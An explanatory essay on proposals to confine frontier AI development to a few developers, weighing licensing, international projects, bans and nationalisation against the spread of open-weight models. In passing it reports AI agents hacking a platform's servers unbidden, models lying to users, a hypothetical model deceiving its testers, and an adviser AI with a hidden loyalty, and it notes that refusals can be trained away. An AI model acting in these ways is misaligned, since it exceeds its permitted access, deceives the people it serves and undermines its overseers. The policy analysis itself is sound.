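# Centralising AI Development for Safety, and the Objection That Open-Weight Models Have Already Spread

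## What do centralised AI development and open-weight models mean?

Some people argue that regulators should allow only a few licensed companies, a single government project or a consortium of states to develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. One objection is that regulators are too late, because anyone can already download capable models and nobody can take those copies back. The first claim is about whether restricting development is desirable and the second is about whether it is feasible, so a person could consistently accept both or reject both.

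Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined a strong version of the first claim in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do. On the second claim, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to the "inevitable and wide spread" of open-weight models, but it does so to support a call to prepare society for the risks, not to judge centralisation.

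### How developers train a model, and what the weights are

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer consists of small units that take in numbers from the layer before, multiply each by a stored number, add up the products and pass the result on. The stored numbers are called weights. A current model has billions of them, set by training rather than by hand. During training, the developer feeds the model an example, and an algorithm compares the model's output with the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats across billions or trillions of examples.

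The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. Pre-training, the broad first round of learning, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with narrower data or with rewards for good answers, and the developer builds a product around it with a chat window, web access and filters. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

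When someone uses the finished model, the weights normally don't change. The user's text is converted to numbers, which pass through the model's layers to produce an answer. Engineers call this step inference, and it requires neither the training data nor the training code. So the developer ends up with what is essentially a file. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at the common two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The largest models are files many times that size.

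Whoever has a model's weights controls the model. If a company keeps the weights private, everyone else has to use the model through the company, which can add safeguards, meaning measures that stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. Some safeguards are part of the service around the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and bans on abusive accounts. A person who runs their own copy can leave these out. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, since developers train models to refuse certain requests, but a person with the weights can train the refusals away. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, compared such a model to a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". A thief who steals the weights of a private model can also remove its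 safeguards, which is why computer security comes up so often in arguments about centralisation.

Someone who controls a model's file may still be unable to use it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and adapting the largest downloadable models requires substantial computing resources and technical expertise.

Those computing resources are usually called compute, meaning the chips, and the time on them, that a developer uses to train or run a model. Newer "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, need more compute to run. Chips are physical objects that have to be manufactured, shipped and powered, so a government can track compute more easily than a file.

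Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on a large set of radiological images, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which this happened after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data.

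Distillation is the training of one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the "teacher". The student's developer needs the teacher's outputs but not its weights, so distillation can spread some of a model's abilities even when its weights are private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who distilled a model with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot directly raise the highest level of capability, because the teacher has to exist first.

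### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A closed model's weights stay with the developer, and everyone else can use the model only through the developer's service. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is an example.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, even if the training data and code stay private. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a powerful current example. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release. The developer can stop offering the download, but it cannot repair flaws in the copies people already have or see what anyone is doing with them.

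Put simply, an open-source model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. According to Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, it requires the developer to supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and the legal freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also provide detailed information about the training data and methods, which is somewhat less demanding than having to provide the data itself.

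Apertus, a Swiss public project that reached version 1.5 in October 2026, meets the stricter standard. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page lists its training data, code, weights and methods as documented and reproducible. This is unusual. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe the Open Source Initiative requires.

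People nevertheless call nearly any model they can download "open source". CBS News, for instance, treats public source code as the test and counts Kimi as both open-weight and open-source, but the Open Source Initiative's definition requires more than public code. Many researchers prefer to describe openness as a spectrum, since developers release different combinations of components. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), from the American non-profit institute Ai2, distinguishes open-weight models, which let people use and adapt AI, from Ai2's own "fully open" releases, which add the training data and code. Ai2's Olmicro models of November 2026 also include snapshots from throughout training because, Ai2 explains, researchers who have only the final weights cannot trace how a model's abilities developed.

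Outsiders can study an open-source model far more thoroughly than one that is only open-weight, and they can rebuild it. This difference matters a good deal for some parts of the dispute over centralisation. But whether anyone can take a model back or keep its safeguards in place depends on whether its weights are public, and they are public for both kinds of model.

### Degrees of centralisation

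The frontier is the most capable models in existence at a given time. Centralisation means confining the training of frontier models to one project or a small set of authorised developers, and proposals differ enormously in how far they would go. From loosest to tightest:

1. Safety rules for all large developers. Any company may train a frontier model, but it must (for instance) test the model for dangerous abilities, publish what it finds and guard the weights against theft. The law puts no cap on the number of developers, so this is regulation without centralisation.
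2. Licences that few can obtain. A developer needs permission before it trains, and the conditions are so demanding that few companies meet them. Much depends on the conditions. Forethought suggests that several projects could coexist while each needs a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI.
3. A handful of authorised companies. The government picks the developers and forbids everyone else to train beyond some level of capability or compute. The chosen companies may go on competing, and the government may bind them to itself through defence contracts or public-private partnerships.
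4. One national project. The government merges the existing projects or shuts down all but the leader, and may in effect nationalise what remains. Forethought mentions a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb.
5. One international project. Several governments fund and direct a single developer together, much as European states run the physics laboratory CERN, and agree not to train rival models at home.

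The order here follows the number of organisations that may train frontier models, which is a poor guide to how many people have a say. An international project would leave the fewest trainers, yet a dozen governments might have to agree on what it did. A single trainer also need not be the only seller. Hadshar and Davidson describe a single project that would do only the pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would fine-tune them and compete to sell access. A national project would centralise development only within its own country or alliance. The "western" project in Forethought's title is in practice an American one, and China would still have its own developers.

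People disagree about what "centralised" means. Hadshar and Davidson use it only for a single project. In the comments under the forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one of them defined it as "just one project doing pre-training", so even a rule requiring officials to approve each new training run would not count. A critic in the same discussion thought it should count, arguing that development is centralised if a central process decides who can train which models, when and by what methods, however many companies there are.

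This disagreement is partly about labels, but each side uses the label that fits its worry. The critic fears that each attempt to build AGI adds a chance of catastrophic failure, and a strict regulator could limit the attempts as well as a monopoly could. Hadshar and Davidson fear that one organisation will have sole control of an immensely powerful technology, which would not be the case with five licensed companies. An argument for licensing may therefore not justify a single project, and may be unaffected by objections to one.

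Slowing AI development is another separate proposal, since a slowdown could bind every developer without eliminating any. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies organised an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that drew more than 1,300 signatures and asked the US government to support an international effort to slow frontier development. Truthout suspects that a slowdown would in practice make the few leading companies indispensable in writing the rules, which would be an indirect form of centralisation.

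### Three dangers

People who want AI to be "safe" may be worried about any of three dangers.

Misuse is harm that people do with the help of an AI system. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that someone had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News reported. The company could notice this and ban the accounts because the model was closed.

Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against the intentions of those who run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a narrower definition, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Its experts judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that current systems were not capable of that. The broader definition also covers smaller incidents, such as one in July 2026 when OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision)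 hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being told to by OpenAI. Confusingly, some writers, including Truthout, also use "loss of control" to mean that a developer can no longer control copies of its weights. That meaning describes open-weight release, and the model may still obey whoever runs it.

Concentration of power is the danger that a small group uses AI to gain power that nobody else can check. Hadshar and Davidson's example is an AI with a "secret loyalty". Officials throughout a government might rely on an AI adviser that its developers have trained to tilt its advice, slightly and undetectably, towards the developers' own interests. At the extreme, Hadshar and Davidson worry about a coup that ends in permanent dictatorship.

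The same measure can reduce one of these dangers and increase another. If a single project tightly restricts access to its model, a would-be terrorist will have a harder time getting it. The restriction doesn't ensure that the model does what the project's staff intend. It also gives the project's leaders exclusive access to a powerful system, which is what people who fear concentrated power want to avoid.

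Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to move faster and spend less on safety than they otherwise would. This pressure can exist between companies, between countries, or both.

### Terms for the spread of capabilities

Proliferation is the spread of an AI capability to more people and organisations. It can happen through open-weight release, theft, distillation, or a second developer working out how to do what the first one did. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it, which is several months by recent estimates. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls a related period the "adaptation buffer". This is the time between a dangerous capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available, during which society can prepare its defences.

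Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a search engine or last year's downloadable model already gives the same dangerous help, a new model's marginal risk may be small.

The last two terms describe what a policy aims to do. A policy with a fixed-capability target aims to deny people a particular level of capability, however old it becomes. For example, a model that can guide a novice through building a biological weapon will be no less worrying in ten years, when it is out of date and runs on a cheap computer. A frontier target covers only the most advanced systems of the moment, perhaps because those are the most likely to escape human control. Under a fixed-capability target, the lag is roughly how long the policy can work before an open-weight model with that capability is released, unless something stops the release.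 The lag under a frontier target is how far ahead the closed developers are.

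## Why do some people want AI development confined to a few developers?

Advocates of centralisation usually offer four safety arguments together. But the arguments rest on different assumptions, and someone who accepts only one of them may not need centralisation.

### The safety arguments

The most familiar argument is that developers racing each other will neglect safety. Making a model safer can take months of extra testing, or mean leaving out useful abilities that the developer can't control. Some researchers call this a "safety tax". A company that accepts these sacrifices while its rivals don't will release later and sell less, so each company has a reason to skimp even if all of them would prefer that everyone took more care. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a plan for a single worldwide developer, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) conclude that competition will favour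 unsafe systems. Elon Musk has indicated that he is in the race because he believes it would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. On this argument, a developer without rivals could be careful without losing business to less careful ones.

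This argument is mainly about loss of control, since a developer in a hurry will do too little to check whether its model behaves as intended. Safeguards against misuse may suffer too. The argument assumes that the hurry comes from competitors the policy can remove. But two licensed companies might race each other as hard as ten did, and a national monopoly would still have foreign rivals.

A small number of sites should also be easier to guard and inspect. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a facility with biometric locks, no internet connection, strict background checks, and teams that know only their own part of the work. One such facility is hard to build, twenty would be much harder, and a thief would only need to get into the least secure of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues more cautiously that pooling development in one institution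 may be an efficient way to keep it safe and secure if each additional frontier developer brings large upfront risks. Guarding the weights mostly protects against misuse by thieves, while inspection can also catch a developer that is careless about losing control of its AI.

But whoever does break into the one site gets the best model in the world, so it has to be much better protected than the twenty would have been. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret, since the US military concealed its nature from the American public while about 130,000 people worked on it. I don't think this example helps them much, because Soviet agents inside the project, including Klaus Fuchs, were sending the bomb's design to Moscow.

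Another argument for confining AI development to a few developers is that it would be easier to stop. Suppose a developer sees signs, halfway through training, that its model is deceiving the people who test it. If nine others are at about the same stage, the developer loses a great deal by stopping and changes little, because the others carry on. A sole developer can halt all development with one decision. Under the MAGIC plan, the consortium would first try to build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones, and would expand slowly from there. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence.

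This argument addresses loss of control, and it assumes more than the others do. The people in charge have to notice the danger in time, want to stop, and have no competitors close behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

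The last safety argument is that dangerous capabilities would reach fewer people if fewer organisations held the weights of dangerous models, because fewer could leak them or give them away. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of how quickly capabilities spread. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. The next month, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT, though Anderljung and colleagues add that copies made this way fall short of the original.

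Private weights and user screening are a reason to expect less misuse, provided that a would-be attacker can't download an equivalent model from another country a few months later. But these precautions have little to do with the number of developers, since twenty companies could all take them and a single developer could still publish its weights. Someone persuaded only by this argument should want rules about security and release. Someone persuaded by the argument about stopping should want one developer worldwide, and would find even a cartel of five little reassurance.

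None of the four reasons eases worries about concentration of power, although some advocates say their plans would also reduce that risk. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper in favour of MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight" of dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues argue that on the present course a private company will probably build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), and that perhaps one to ten people would then control it. Both papers compare their plans with a future in which a few executives control the most powerful AI. That comparison may favour an accountable international body or a halt, but it doesn't support a plan that gives one government the same control.

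### Licences for dangerous models

The most prominent proposal in 2023 was licensing. On 16 May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. He was open to either an American or a global agency, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). Six days later, OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict their deployment, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

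*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July. Its 24 contributors included academics, policy researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that regulators should step in before a model's release because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and capabilities spread. The paper considers requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a drug, and possibly another licence to develop one at all. The case for the development licence is that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that a company may use a model heavily internally without ever releasing it. There are precedents in the US, where anyone who wants to test an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens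 have to register with the government.

Under this licensing scheme, companies would still control training, and the government would not choose them or cap their number. The scheme would exclude developers that could not meet its conditions, which might include security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues recognised that this would be a problem for small companies and suggested subsidies. They also wrote that regulation can strengthen incumbents and that its designers should actively combat this. They thought licences could be an excessive burden for the models of 2023.

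So any fall in the number of developers would be a side effect, which the paper tries to limit but which could still be large. OpenAI was among the companies best able to afford a licence. That is a fair reason to scrutinise the conditions it would favour, but it isn't evidence that anyone asked for a monopoly.

### One developer for the whole world

MAGIC goes much further. It would be the only institution on Earth allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would outlaw all other attempts. The proposed limit on training runs is 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or a million billion billion individual calculations. Governments would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs. They would also track specialised chips and restrict their export to countries that didn't join.

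Private companies and national governments would lose the right to train above the limit. AI for narrow purposes, such as reading medical scans, would remain legal. States that joined would share in the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries, but most would not get access to the research. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that open membership conflicts with security. They also concede that a single institution might slow down safety research, which tends to benefit from many groups trying different things. Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. They don't discuss whether states would agree to this, though a companion paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), contains a draft treaty for the moratorium.

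People often call a plan like this a "CERN for AI", but they use the same phrase for proposals that have little in common with it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed an early version, an international laboratory on CERN's scale with generous funding for basic research. According to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), his laboratory would share its results with the world, which is close to the opposite of MAGIC's secrecy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists three possible missions for such a laboratory: training frontier models, building AI for public goods such as clean energy, or studying how to control AI. Only a laboratory that trained frontier models would compete with the companies, and even that one would need a separate ban to become a monopoly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) develops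 the safety-research version, which depends on other developers continuing to exist because the leading ones would agree to give the laboratory access to their models.

### Stopping everyone

MIRI's draft agreement sets the same limit of 10²⁴ operations as MAGIC and relies on the same control of chips, but it exempts nobody. Scher and colleagues include a joint global project among the rival plans they reject, arguing that no one, including an international body, knows how to make superintelligence safe.

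The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council that could later admit others. Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal everywhere. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. To make this enforceable, the agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so both downloadable models used several times the limit.

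The draft would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. After four more years at that rate, a developer at the legal limit could train a model that would take about 80 times that much computing today. The MAGIC plan would lower the limit as methods improved. Scher and colleagues fear that this would eventually mean policing ordinary home computers, so they would rather stop research that makes training more efficient, at least where it advances general AI.

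MIRI therefore wants no frontier developers for as long as the danger lasts, possibly for decades. The draft suggests a globally monitored development project as one condition for lifting the ban, so the ban might end with a single developer. The case for the ban draws heavily on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book argues at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but far less fully that a treaty is the best way to prevent this or that governments must enact one now, so a reader could accept the danger and still prefer a different remedy.

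Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a domestic bill with similar aims in September 2026, which also doesn't reserve development for a few chosen developers. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency, according to Common Dreams.

### A national project to win the race

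The best-known call for a national AI project aims to speed up development, not slow it down. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made it the first recommendation of its 2024 report. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) says Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The plan would also give the government broad authority to sign and fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

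Contracts and money would not stop another company from training a model. The commission's wording even allows for several projects at once, since it refers to "companies". Two papers describe what a more exclusive version might involve. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expects a successful national project to absorb friendly developers and block hostile ones, but leaves open whether this would produce one large project or several within one organisation. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project under direct government control, which might buy so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, even without a legal ban. It also warns that a project run without enough caution could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

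A project of this sort might improve safety by ending the race between American companies and by being easier to guard. But it would also intensify the race with China, which is the reason for having it. Someone who supports centralisation because of race dynamics therefore has reason to be wary of the commission's plan, even though it resembles the other proposals. The plan's premise is also disputed. A freelance journalist, writing in the Obsolete Newsletter, called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare".

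### Public ownership

In 2026 a different group began to call for state control. Their main complaint is that a few rich people own a technology that will affect everyone.

In June, Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a hostile account, describes a public fund that would hold the shares, with the government getting votes, board seats and the power to block decisions it thought harmful to citizens. Sanders justified the tax by saying that the companies had trained their models on humanity's books, art, code and conversations. The fund would first pay dividends to all Americans and later support services such as healthcare and housing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would remain competitors. The government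 might use its half of each company to slow development, but it would also profit if development continued at full speed.

President Trump also showed some interest in public stakes. Mike Dolan noted in his Reuters column *Automatic for the people?* that the government had already taken a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel and that officials had held early talks with AI companies about shares. The emphasis was on sharing the profits.

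In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the American journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) combines the complaint about ownership with an argument from danger. He contends that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that oligarchs should not have it. He adds that outsiders can't see into the laboratories, so they can't tell whether the people there are building an extinction machine or exaggerating to raise the value of their shares. This is a strong argument for inspection, but it supports nationalisation only if a government would be more trustworthy than the companies. Even then, it doesn't settle how many developers there should be, because a state that bought every frontier company could merge them or leave them competing.

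The Five Star Movement, an Italian opposition party, put "state-run artificial intelligence" into its programme in September 2026 to keep Big Tech's excessive power from influencing public institutions. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) objected that the slogan confuses state ownership with technological independence, which private Italian or European companies might also provide. The newspaper also mentions a column by Beppe Severgnini in the *Corriere della Sera* titled "Nationalising AI: it can be done, indeed it must be done".

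Five Star's first concrete step was to propose a budget amendment in November. It would give the defence ministry €20 million a year for three years to develop its own AI, independent of foreign infrastructure, as the Italian news site Open reported in *Manovra, il M5s vuole 60 milioni per un'AI militare italiana* (2026). Universities and defence companies could apply for the money. The system would help with administration, logistics, analysis and planning, and the amendment rules out autonomous use of force. The €60 million total is far too little to produce a frontier developer, and the amendment would add an AI project in Italy without excluding any other developer.

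### Demands that critics have misattributed

Critics often attribute the most extreme proposal to people who asked for something else. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes that "the argument is always the same": that government must centrally manage powerful technology, or perhaps own it, for the sake of safety, security, jobs or sharing wealth. But the proposals differ. Anderljung and colleagues asked for licences without public ownership, Sanders asked for public ownership without a limit on the number of companies, and MIRI wants to prevent the technology from existing. Thierer could fairly say that all of these would give governments more power, but an objection to state ownership isn't an argument against requiring a safety test.

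People also use the word "nationalisation" to mean different things. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) uses it for federal stakes in private companies. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, extends it to subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. Holding half of a company's shares and a veto would bring a government close to controlling it, but holding the 5 percent stake that OpenAI reportedly discussed with the US government would not. Neither arrangement would by itself reduce the number of developers.

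Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, claimed that Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to talk about government intervention to escape legal liability and secure their finances, and he predicted that his own clients would sue unless nationalisation followed. Whether or not he is right about their motives, neither Altman nor Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mentions nationalisation, as Il Foglio points out. Altman favours federal regulation of the most powerful companies, and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls for regulation, international coordination and scrutiny inside the laboratories, all of which could apply to any number of developers.

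## Would fewer developers make AI safer?

The answer depends partly on what a single project would replace. Hadshar and Davidson compare it with several American companies under reasonably good regulation, and they doubt that merging those companies would do much to stop AI from escaping human control. They think it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad overall, but they lean towards bad, mainly because they fear concentrated power. However, they put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers didn't intend) below 10 percent, which is lower than many people's estimates, and they admit that good regulation may not happen. A reader who thinks this risk is higher, or who has less faith in regulators, could accept most of their analysis and still prefer a single project.

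### Competition between companies

Merging rival companies would end the commercial race between them. Hadshar and Davidson expect this to reduce haste less than one might think, because teams inside the merged project could still compete and a government can slow several companies down without merging them. If a government requires every company to wait three months for a safety test, no company loses ground to its rivals by waiting.

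Some evidence suggests that companies won't wait voluntarily. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful, so if it won't promise to stop while others carry on, its less careful rivals probably won't either.

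This is a change in what a company promises, which is weaker evidence than a company failing to pause when it should have. Competition doesn't always prevent pauses. OpenAI had close competitors when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it still paused some of its work and delayed the release of its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A national monopoly could also attach Anthropic's condition to its own promises, with China as the competitor.

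Competition can also raise safety standards. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a company has a reason to look for faults in a competitor's system, to publish safety research that makes it look more responsible, and to build a safer product if customers want one and can tell the difference. OpenAI's promise in September 2026 to match Anthropic's offer to host outside evaluators looks like an example. A sole developer would have less reason to do these things.

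A commenter on the forum version of Forethought's paper had seen no such upward pressure. The commenter said companies were publishing little safety research that mattered for their products, and didn't expect them to hand valuable secrets to competitors. The commenter also argued that customers could do little to reward safety, since perhaps fewer than 500 people could check a technical argument that one AI system was aligned and another wasn't. One of the paper's authors replied that 500 might be enough if everyone else deferred to them, as people already defer to regulators.

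The two returned to the subject later, after several companies had released models that blatantly lied to users. Many customers, including the critic, had switched to these models anyway because they were more capable. The author agreed that this was discouraging and had also become more worried about racing. But the author doubted that a typical government-led project would do much better, and now thought that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

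### The race with China

A single American project would still have Chinese competitors. Hadshar and Davidson think the pressure to race depends mostly on the size of the lead, which would mean the US might be able to go more slowly later by going faster now.

Suppose American developers are six months ahead, roughly the gap that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025. When AI reaches about human level, and further progress becomes most dangerous, the Americans can pause for up to six months without falling behind. Now suppose that pooling all American compute in one project gets them there four months sooner. They can then pause for up to ten months, at a time when Hadshar and Davidson think safety research is especially valuable.

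China's response could cancel this out. If the Chinese government merged its own developers in reply and they also gained four months, the American lead would return to six months, and if they gained seven, it would shrink to three. Either way, both countries would reach the dangerous point sooner, with less safety research done. China might instead try to slow the Americans down. Hadshar and Davidson mention a blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

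Even a ten-month lead helps only if someone is willing to use it. A government that has set up a project to beat China will find it politically awkward to stop the project while it is winning. The "Manhattan Project-like program" that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024 would have this problem. Officials would also be acting on their estimate of the lead, which could be quite wrong.

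In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the idea that China will race whatever the US does. They argue that people who believe this are treating the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing regardless of what the other does, even though both would do better if neither raced than if both did. In their example, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

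They object that racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and that the winner would suffer from them too. One is a preventive war, which a country might start because it expects its rival's AGI to bring world domination. Suppose, for illustration, that the added danger lowers each country's score by 1.5 points for every country that races. A country that races alone now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if neither raced. If both race, each gets −1, and a country that holds back while its rival races gets −1.5. So racing is only worthwhile for a country that expects its rival to race. If the US announced a national project to beat China, China would have good reason to expect the US to race.

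So far I have assumed that merging would make the US faster.

A forum commenter expected the reverse, that centralising would slow progress massively. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. They see this as a drawback because it would shrink the lead over China. The commenter saw it as perhaps the best reason to centralise, because it would leave more time to make AI safe. One of the authors called that position reasonable but didn't favour slowing everything down equally. A project that takes months to approve a training run may also take months to approve a safety experiment.

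The commenters also argued about precedents. The Manhattan Project was fast, but hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a government merges existing projects. Nuclear fusion research may be a closer comparison. One commenter blamed its slow progress on a faction that won most of the government money for half a century and spent it on one type of large reactor, leaving other designs short of funding. Another thought progress was slow mainly because fusion needed better materials and electronics, and that the field became centralised because the problem was so difficult. Neither example seems enough to show how a merged AI project would perform.

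A joint project between the US and China would end the race between them. One author thought the case for this was probably stronger than the case for merging American companies, since the US government can regulate its own companies but nobody can regulate both countries. But in a separate reply, the authors' side called an agreement between the two governments really unlikely. Another commenter expected spies to pass everything learned in the joint project to secret national projects.

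### Theft of weights

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and better access to the government's security experts. Hadshar and Davidson think its weights would be harder to steal, all else being equal. But a project that contained all of America's best AI work would also be a more tempting target, and China might attack it earlier and with greater effort. The project might also have as many employees as the companies it replaced, or more. One of the two writers imagines the government replacing three companies of 100 employees each with a project of 1,000 because it wants to beat China, which would give spies more than three times as many people to try to recruit.

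A commenter used invented numbers to argue that several projects would still be worse than one. Suppose hackers have a 50 percent chance of getting into a single project. With three projects, they have to divide their effort, and their chance against each falls to 33 percent. Their chance of getting into at least one is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 percent. On these numbers, the single project is safer unless it attracts attacks serious enough to raise the hackers' chance of success above 70 percent.

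One of the authors replied that several projects only need to be secure enough, not as secure as a single project. This author expected that the US government could protect two to five projects to a very high standard. The critics doubted this, and the authors list it among the points they could be wrong about.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is more likely to stop ordinary thieves from stealing model weights than to stop China, which is highly capable and would have a stronger motive than it does now. So a single project might well reduce misuse by criminals and terrorists without doing much to protect the American lead.

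### The urn

A commenter made an argument for having few developers that applies even if nobody is in a hurry. The commenter compared each attempt to build AGI to drawing a ball from an urn, where some balls are aligned AI systems and others are misaligned. If a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, people should draw as few balls as possible and inspect each one carefully before drawing another.

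Suppose that each project has a 5 percent chance of disaster. With five projects, the overall risk depends on how their failures are related and on whether one failure is enough to cause a disaster for everyone. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Assumptions about the five projects | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Each fails independently, and one failure is enough | 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% |
| The same, but regulation halves each project's risk to 2.5% | 1 − 0.975⁵ ≈ 12% |
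| There is a 4% chance that all fail together, and each has a further 1% chance of failing alone | 1 − 0.96 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 9% |
| Either all of them fail or none do | 5% |
| Each fails independently, but the others can contain one or two failures | ≈ 0.1% |

The risk rises from 5 to 23 percent only if failures are independent. If all five companies use similar methods and would make the same mistakes, each additional project adds little risk. But correlation can at most reduce the risk from five projects to the risk from one. The result is reversed in the last row of the table because a sole developer has no other projects to contain its failure. The argument therefore depends mainly on the assumption that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

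The commenter defended this assumption by arguing that destroying is easier than protecting. People die easily, terrorists often succeed, and an aligned AI that arrives three months before a misaligned one may not be able to do much in that time. The defences that would work, such as strict control over who may use large amounts of compute, closely resemble centralisation anyway.

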